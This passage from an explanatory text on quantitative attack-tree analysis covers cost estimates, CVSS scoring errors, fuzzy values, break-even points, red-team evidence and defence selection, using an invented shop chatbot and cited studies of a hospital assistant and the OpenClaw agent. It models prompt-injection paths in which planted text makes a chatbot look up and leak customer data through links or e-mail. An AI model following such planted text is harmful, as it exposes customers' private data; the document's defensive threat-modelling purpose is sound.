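*Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) reports experts' estimates for 16 types of project that differed in their security measures. The experts estimated that two weeks would give at least an even chance of finding a serious, previously unknown flaw in each type. None of the measures made a striking difference to their estimates.

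Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad (2013), in *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*, asked 21 experts about websites that don't properly check what users enter. The experts estimated that a tester would need 7 hours to be 95% certain of finding a flaw if the developers had used none of four security measures, and 53 hours if they had used all four.

A leaf of the attack tree needs the average time to find a flaw instead, which is about 18 hours with all four measures and 2.3 hours with none if the chance of finding a flaw is the same in every hour. These figures are still expert judgements. Weighting the experts improves them only if experts who do well on the questions with known answers also do well on the one whose answer is unknown.

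#### Errors in CVSS scores

CVSS, which Nagaraja and Bahsi used for the hospital assistant, replaces an open estimate with a few fixed questions, but people still answer them differently. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, gave 73 people 90 minutes to score 30 software flaws and compared their answers with those of the expert group behind CVSS. The participants were 35 students without security training, 19 students with it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience.

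The security professionals and the students with security training both made fewer errors than the untrained students, but the professionals had no clear overall advantage over the trained students. The professionals did do better at judging whether an attack needs another person to act, a question that matters for branch C at the shop. Participants who said they were confident made significantly fewer errors on two of the questions about harm, but not on any of the four that determine the exploitability score.

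A nearly correct score can also come from wrong answers. One of the untrained students confidently gave wrong answers to all seven questions about a flaw in Microsoft's fax software. The answers give an exploitability score of 1.62, close to the reference value of 1.83, because the errors partly cancel out. A professional who made only one mistake gets 2.52, which is further from the reference value. A second analyst checking a CVSS score should therefore compare the individual answers as well as the total.

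*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 professional CVSS users, who disagreed about the attack vector and user interaction even for some of the most widespread types of flaw. If one analyst rates the attack vector "network" and user interaction "none", and another rates them "local" and "required", the first analyst's exploitability score is more than twice as high.

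### Using ranges

After the exercise, some of Holm and colleagues' experts said they would have preferred to give a probability distribution instead of a single number. A range is the simplest way to record this uncertainty. Even a careful test leaves a wide range. If 5 of 200 tries at the shop's lookup (leaf B3) succeed, the measured rate is 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. At six minutes per try, the expected time to a first success could be from 1.7 to 12 hours.

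If the analyst widens the range further and estimates that the lookup takes the skilled attacker between 1 and 20 hours, branch B costs between $300 and $2,200. The cheapest attack still costs no more than $960, because branch C costs $960 and is cheaper than branch B whenever the lookup takes more than 7.6 hours.

If several leaves have cost ranges, the analyst can calculate the cost of the top event twice, once with every leaf at its lowest cost and once with every leaf at its highest. This gives the full range, but both extremes may be very unlikely.

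Separate ranges for two paths can be misleading if the paths share a leaf. At the shop, both ways of getting the customer's login lead to leaf A3, logging in and asking the chatbot. If A3 takes between 0.5 and 10 hours, the trickery path costs $1,050 to $2,000 and the purchase path costs $1,650 to $2,600. The ranges overlap, but trickery is always $600 cheaper, because A3 takes equally long on both paths.

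An analyst may also have a value for a whole branch. The leaf values in branch B add up to $600, but they might need correcting if the shop's fraud records show a cost of $400 for a similar attack. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) deals with missing and contradictory values.

#### Fuzzy values

A fuzzy number gives each value in a range a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, instead of treating all the values as equally believable. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) explains how to calculate with fuzzy numbers in an attack tree.

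In one of their examples, the first number is 2 with a confidence of 0.4 or 3 with a confidence of 1. The second is 5 with a confidence of 1 or 6 with a confidence of 0.6. Their sum can be 8 in two ways. A combination is only as believable as its less believable number, so 2 + 6 gets 0.4 and 3 + 5 gets 1. The sum 8 takes the higher confidence, which is 1. The sum 7 can only be 2 + 5, which gets 0.4, and 9 can only be 3 + 6, which gets 0.6.

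For the shop, the analyst could say that confidence rises from 0 at one hour to 1 at four hours, then falls to 0 at 20 hours. This is called a triangular fuzzy number, after the shape of its graph. The cost of branch B is then also triangular, with corners at $300, $600 and $2,200. Taking the minimum of the costs of branches B and C cuts the triangle off at $960, where the confidence is still about 0.78. Dang and colleagues show that the minimum of two triangular numbers is not always triangular, so software has to store the whole curve instead of three corners.

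They also show how a careless calculation can give one leaf two values at once. In their example, a bank robber can get in by a route that takes no time or one that takes 5 minutes, and opening the vault takes either 50 or 60 minutes. The fastest attack therefore takes 50 or 60 minutes. If the analyst compares every possible time for one path with every possible time for the other, 55 minutes also appears, because one of the comparisons assumes that the vault takes 60 minutes on the first path and 50 on the second.

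The bottom-up algorithm avoids this mistake in a tree without shared leaves, because it chooses the way in before adding the vault. For trees with shared leaves, Dang and colleagues show that the decision diagrams used for ordinary values don't work with fuzzy ones. They leave the problem open.

#### Probabilities and misleading averages

A confidence of 0.78 is not a 78% chance. Actual probabilities are more useful if the analyst can justify them, because they let the analyst calculate how often each path would be the cheapest. Replacing each probability distribution with its average before the calculation can make attacks look more expensive than they are.

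Suppose an attacker has two paths, each equally likely to cost $100 or $900, independently of the other. Each costs $500 on average, so a calculation with averages gives $500. But an attacker who learns both costs first pays $900 only if both paths are expensive, which happens a quarter of the time. He pays

0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $900 = $300

on average. With ten such paths, he would pay about $101. If one hidden fact made all the paths cheap or expensive together, his average would stay at $500. An attacker with two independent paths gains from finding out their costs as long as this costs him less than $200.

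The same thing happens at the shop. If the triangle for the lookup is a probability distribution, with its peak at four hours, the average lookup takes 8.3 hours. The analyst can then get three different answers:

- With the most likely time, the cheapest attack is branch B, at $600.
- With the average time, branch B costs $1,033, so the cheapest attack is branch C, at $960.
- If the attacker learns how long the lookup takes before choosing between B and C, he pays about $824 on average.

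Branch B is the cheapest about half the time. A spreadsheet can estimate the third figure by drawing thousands of random lookup times, calculating the tree for each and averaging the results. If the same fact affects several leaf values, the analyst should draw those values together.

### Break-even values

A break-even value is the value at which a conclusion changes. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the leaf's true value. In the next table, the total cost of one leaf changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

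| Leaf | Estimate | Branch B stops being the cheapest if the leaf costs |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Trick the customer | $1,000 | less than $550 |
| A2. Buy a stolen login | $1,600 | less than $550 |
| A3. Log in and ask | $50 | no value |
| B1. Open an account | $55 | more than $415 |
| B2. Learn the customer's number | $125 | more than $485 |
| B3. Get the chatbot to look it up | $420 | more than $780 |
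| C1. Place the text | $110 | no value |
| C2. Have the chatbot follow the text | $620 | less than $260 |
| C3. Receive the data | $230 | no value |

An error of less than a factor of two in the estimate for A1 or B3 would change which path is cheapest, so these are the leaves to test next. The estimate for opening an account could be seven times too low and the cheapest path would stay the same. The shop doesn't need better estimates for A3, C1 and C3 to identify the cheapest path, because even if one of them were free, its branch would still cost more than $600.

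#### The objection of false precision

A figure like $600 implies more precision than the leaf estimates support, so the analyst should report it with a range. But some conclusions hold even if the estimates are badly wrong.

The shop can conclude, for example, that a skilled attacker could get the address for less than $1,000. This holds whether the lookup takes one hour or 20, because branch C costs $960. The cheapest path also stays the same at any hourly rate up to $362. Above that rate, buying the login would be cheaper than branch B. The ranking would not change if the analyst had underestimated every leaf by the same factor.

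Rankings are less reliable when some estimates are too low and others too high. If branch B costs 27% more than estimated and the estimate for branch C is 27% too high, C is actually cheaper. Errors of 27% would not be surprising, since the average prediction in Holm and colleagues' exercise was more than twice the observed success rate. The analyst should treat B and C as equally cheap until a test shows which costs less.

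Conclusions that depend on a narrow margin are the least reliable. With the earlier figures of $800 for the data and an average penalty of $250, the attacker expects to lose $50 on branch B, so the shop looks secure against him. But he would expect a profit if the lookup took less than 3.5 hours instead of the estimated 4. No realistic estimate of the lookup time is that accurate, so this result can't support a claim that the shop is secure.

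### What a red team's failure shows

A red team is a group of specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. If the team fails within its budget, the shop has evidence that a successful attack on the tested version would cost more than that budget for that team, with its skills and tools. Another team may know a faster method.

Even for the same team, the bound is lower than the time spent, because the team may have been unlucky. Suppose a specialist works on the lookup for 20 hours without success. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that the lookup takes him at least 6.7 hours on average. The break-even value is 7.6 hours, so the test doesn't rule out branch B as the cheapest. Ruling it out would take about 23 hours without success.

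A short test can easily miss a weakness. In the exercise studied by Holm and colleagues, 17 of 18 attacks on the hardest system failed and one succeeded. At that rate, a red team that made only five attempts would have had about a 75% chance of failing every time, and the owner might have concluded that the system was secure.

A red team also can't test every attack. The shop's team would not normally be allowed to buy a stolen login or deceive a real customer, so if it failed on branches B and C, the analyst would learn nothing about branch A. The team's report should list the leaves it tried, the hours it spent on each and the attacks it wasn't allowed to try. The analyst can then put "at least" values on the tested leaves and leave the others unchanged.

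### When to estimate again

Besides the test date, an estimate needs a list of events after which someone has to check it. For the shop, the list could look like this:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or its filters | Repeat the tests of leaves B3 and C2 |
| Someone publishes or sells a new attack tool | Time and cost of the affected leaves, for every attacker profile |
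| The shop connects the chatbot to something new, such as customers' e-mails | The tree itself, then the values of any new leaves |
| The shop changes its login or account rules | Leaves A1 to A3 and B1 |
| An attack succeeds at this shop or a similar one | Whether the tree contains the path, and whether its cost and time fit |

A new model can make an old estimate too high or too low. A new tool only gives attackers another option, so it can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but not raise it. The same is true of a new connection, unless the shop adds new controls with it. Delaying the checks for new tools and connections can therefore only make the shop look safer than it is.

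The shop may not hear about a new tool for months, so it also needs a fixed date for the next review. A quick check is often enough. For example, if testers repeat the lookup test after a model update and the expected time is still clearly below 7.6 hours, branch B is still cheaper than branch C, and they don't need to measure the lookup more precisely.

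## Using the tree to choose defences

A shop can also use its tree to decide which control to add first. The analyst adds a possible control, changes the values of the steps it affects, and recalculates the cheapest attack.

### Adding controls to the tree

An attack-defence tree is an attack tree with added nodes for the defender's controls. In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012), the analyst can attach a control to any node. In the paper's example, an attacker can reach a server as an insider, attack it from outside, or steal the machine. A firewall stops the outside attack but leaves the other two options open, so a control can work perfectly without making the top event impossible.

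According to Kordy and colleagues, the earlier "defence trees" had controls only on the leaves. Placing a control higher up is useful when it hinders several steps. In the example shop, a warning about fake e-mails would hinder only leaf A1, tricking the customer. A code sent to the customer's phone would also hinder the use of a bought login, so the analyst can attach it to the parent node, "Get the login".

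An attacker may be able to disable a control. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia et al., 2024) gives the example of a thief who wants to steal the Mona Lisa. The museum protects the door with an alarm, but the thief can disable it if he gets both the username and the password. The alarm adds the cost of disabling it to the thief's path, but doesn't close the path.

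The analyst has to decide whether each control removes a leaf or makes it more expensive. Tying the look-up tool to the logged-in account would remove leaf B3. A filter against planted text would probably only make leaf C2 more expensive. If it halved the success rate of each try, the expected cost of C2 would double from $620 to $1,240.

The calculation still works from the leaves up to the root. *ADTool* (2013), which describes software for drawing and analysing these trees, reports that adding defences doesn't require more computing power.

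### Three controls for the shop

The shop is considering three controls. As before, all the figures are invented.

- **Tied lookup** ($2,000): the chatbot can look up only the logged-in customer's orders.
- **Outbound block** ($1,000): the chatbot can't send data to outside addresses.
- **Stronger login** ($3,000): getting a customer's login costs any attacker $500 more, whether he tricks the customer or buys it.

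The last three columns of the table show the cost of the cheapest remaining attack for each attacker.

| Controls | Cost to the shop | Skilled attacker | Novice with the $50 tool | Novice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600 | $150 | $370 |
| Tied lookup | $2,000 | $960 | $370 | $370 |
| Outbound block | $1,000 | $600 | $150 | $370 |
| Stronger login | $3,000 | $600 | $150 | $870 |
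| Tied lookup and outbound block | $3,000 | $1,050 | $370 | $370 |
| Tied lookup and stronger login | $5,000 | $960 | $870 | $870 |
| Outbound block and stronger login | $4,000 | $600 | $150 | $870 |
| All three | $6,000 | $1,550 | $870 | $870 |

The tied lookup closes branch B, in which the attacker uses his own account, but not branch C, because there the chatbot looks up the right customer's data in that customer's own session. The skilled attacker's minimum cost therefore rises from $600 to $960, the cost of branch C. The tool-equipped novice switches to tricking the customer, and his minimum rises from $150 to $370.

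The outbound block then closes branch C, because the attacker can no longer receive the data. This raises the skilled attacker's minimum to $1,050. If the shop had started with the stronger login, his minimum would have stayed at $600, because he would have kept using branch B.

A control's benefit is how much it raises the cost of the attacker's best remaining option, not the cost of the leaf it protects. Against the skilled attacker, closing branch B completely is worth $360, the same as making it $360 more expensive. However, a new tool could cancel the price increase, whereas the tied lookup would still block the attack.

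Testing each control alone would give the wrong answer. The outbound block has no benefit by itself, but it adds $90 to the skilled attacker's cost once the lookup is tied. The stronger login adds $500 to his cost, but only once the shop has both of the other controls.

The best defence also depends on the attacker. The novice without the tool already prefers tricking the customer, so only the stronger login, of the three defences, affects him. The stronger login is also the only one that affects the attack with the shortest working time, 1.5 hours, in which the attacker buys the login.

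#### Comparing the gain with the shop's spending

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* presents a way to calculate the most useful combinations of controls. The result is a Pareto front of the defender's spending and the attacker's minimum cost. In this model, the attacker sees which controls are in place before choosing an attack.

For the skilled attacker, the front contains four choices: no controls, the tied lookup, the tied lookup with the outbound block, and all three controls. Every other combination costs more than some option that protects the shop at least as well. A shop with $5,000 that worries about all three attackers would still do better with the tied lookup and the stronger login. The cheapest attack by any of the three would then cost $870, compared with $370 with the tied lookup and the outbound block.

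The $2,000 for the tied lookup isn't directly comparable with the $360 increase in the attacker's cost, because the shop pays once to protect all its customers, while attackers pay the extra amount each time they attack.

The paper's case study is a thief who wants money from a bank account, with costs in arbitrary units. He can steal the card and use a cash machine, or use online banking. One version of the calculation counts a shared phishing step twice:

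| Defender spends | Controls | Thief's cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 90, at the cash machine |
| 30 | Cover the keypad | 150, online |
| 50 | Cover the keypad and require a text-message code | 165, at the cash machine with a camera |

The second control adds only 15, because the thief can get around the covered keypad with a camera. A strong password is never part of the best set of controls.

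When the calculation counts the phishing step only once, the cheapest attack without controls is online and costs 80. Covering the keypad has no benefit by itself, because that attack doesn't use the cash machine. The front starts with a control that costs 20, apparently the text-message code, and raises the minimum attack cost to 90. Spending 50 raises it to 140. Counting a shared leaf twice can therefore lead the defender to first buy a control that has no benefit by itself.

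### Closing every way out

The shop example assumes that one outbound block closes every route to the attacker. The analyst should check this assumption. In the MATRA study of the OpenClaw personal agent, Van hamme and colleagues judged that cutting off the command tool's network access wasn't enough to prevent a leak of customer data.

They added two controls for the remaining routes. One limits e-mail to approved recipients, and the other checks the agent's replies and removes or rewrites links that contain encoded data. If the shop blocked e-mail but not links in chat replies, leaf C3 would become an OR node with one child blocked and the other open. The attacker's cost would rise only if using links was more expensive than using e-mail.

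Van hamme and colleagues also rated controls for two other harms:

| Harm | Control | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes the agent overload the database | Limits on query time, estimated query cost and connections | 9 | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

The second control would also stop the agent from cancelling unpaid bookings, which the developer had asked it to do. They also list the option of having a person confirm each change before it becomes final. The shop could face a similar choice if customers want the chatbot to e-mail them receipts. It could allow e-mail only to the address on the customer's account rather than block all e-mail.

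These expert ratings can't show which of the successful controls works best, because the method never scores a high-impact harm below 3.

### Comparing defences for the hospital assistant

In their second study, Nagaraja and Bahsi compared sets of controls for the hospital assistant. They represented each control as a change to one or more of the CVSS factors that determine exploitability. Strong multi-factor authentication, for example, changes the privileges required to hijack a user's account from low to high, which lowers that leaf's exploitability from 2.84 to 1.23.

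However, the group of preconditions for prompt injection still scores 3.89, because an attacker can hijack a user's computer instead. Binding each session to the user's device lowers that leaf's score to 1.62 and the group's to 2.84. Adding multi-factor authentication as well still wouldn't lower the group's score, because the leaf for an authorised user with bad intentions also scores 2.84.

Their cost rating for each control, from 1 to 4, covers engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. Level 1 might be a small change by one engineer that users don't notice, while level 4 involves a programme across the whole organisation and major changes to how people work. They then compared four scenarios for the prompt-injection path:

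| Scenario | Preconditions | Injection step | Whole path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one precondition (device binding) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden the injection step only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

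Controls on the injection step, such as cleaning the input and separating instructions from other text, lower the path's exploitability more than device binding does, even though an attacker can still reach the model as easily as before. Adding human approval to a system with hardened preconditions doesn't lower the path score further, because the preconditions already limit it to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that this result helps defenders avoid adding two controls for the same reduction, though they still see human approval as a useful safeguard for high-impact medical actions.

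By the same arithmetic, if the hospital hardened only the injection step, human approval would lower the path score from 2.22 to 1.62, the same as with all the preconditions hardened. In the study's other detailed example, which covers errors in the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, hardening only the execution step was also enough to reach 1.62.

#### How to read the costs and reductions

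The cost levels can mislead because each range shows only the levels of the cheapest and most expensive controls in a set. Hardening all the preconditions includes the same device binding as hardening one, plus five other controls, but it might look cheaper because it is rated 2–3 instead of 3. The levels are rankings, so adding them up wouldn't give a total cost. A shop that wants to compare sets of controls needs an estimate in money or working hours.

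Nagaraja and Bahsi modelled the reductions rather than measuring them. Multi-factor authentication lowers the hijacking leaf's score to 44% of its previous value, but that figure comes from the fixed CVSS weights, not from a test of how much harder attacks became.

The CVSS factors also capture few of the differences between controls. Attack complexity is either low or high, so once one control has raised it to high, adding a second control that affects only complexity doesn't change the score. A weak filter and an excellent one could therefore get the same score.

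The two studies disagree about how much filters and similar controls help against prompt injection. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's scenario, these controls lower the score of the injection step from 3.89 to 2.22. Van hamme and colleagues still rate the likelihood of manipulating OpenClaw's model as high, because current defences can't rule out injection. They recommend concentrating on what the agent can do after an injection. The shop could settle the question for its own chatbot by testing leaf C2 with and without the filter.

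### Detecting attacks

Some controls, such as alerts, logs and later audits, detect attacks instead of preventing them. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave the exploitability score unchanged for these controls because they usually don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once. The controls can still limit harm by helping the hospital respond sooner.

This is reasonable for an attack that works on the first try. If a thief logs in with the customer's password and asks for the address, an alert an hour later comes too late to stop him. The alert may still increase his chance of being caught, which matters to an attacker who weighs penalties against profit.

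When an attack needs many tries, however, the shop can respond to the failures. Leaf B3 takes 40 tries on average, and each new account costs the skilled attacker $55, including his time. The table extends the earlier estimate for closing accounts after ten failed tries, assuming the shop notices every failure and has no other controls.

| The shop closes an account after | Accounts needed on average | Branch B, skilled attacker | Branch B, novice with tool |
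|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $600 | $150 |
| Ten failed tries | 4.5 | about $790 | about $200 |
| Five failed tries | 8.4 | about $1,010 | about $260 |

With a limit of five, the skilled attacker would switch to branch C, so his minimum cost would be $960, the same as under the tied lookup. The ban is less effective against the novice because his time is worth less and a new account costs him only $15. His minimum cost would be about $260, compared with $370 under the tied lookup.

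Bans work better if accounts are hard to replace. Suppose the shop required a new phone number for every account, and each number cost the attacker $20. This would add $20 to branch B without bans, but about $90 if the shop banned accounts after ten failed tries. A strict limit could lock out honest customers who mistype a number, so the shop should check its records for how often that happens.

Detection can also make it more expensive to attack many customers. In the earlier example, an attacker with 1,000 victims paid $12 for each because he spread $2,000 of preparation across them. If the shop had noticed the attack and blocked the method after ten victims, each would have cost him $210. But this would not protect the first victim, and the shop's top event concerns just one customer.

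*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes attack-countermeasure trees, which have separate kinds of node for detecting an attack and mitigating it. This helps because an alert doesn't stop an attack unless someone or something acts on it. If the shop detected 80% of attacks and responded in time to half of those, it would stop only 40% of all attacks.

A later version adds nodes for deception. The shop could create a fake customer number and watch for requests about it. An attacker guessing numbers might try it, while an honest customer would normally enter it only by mistake.
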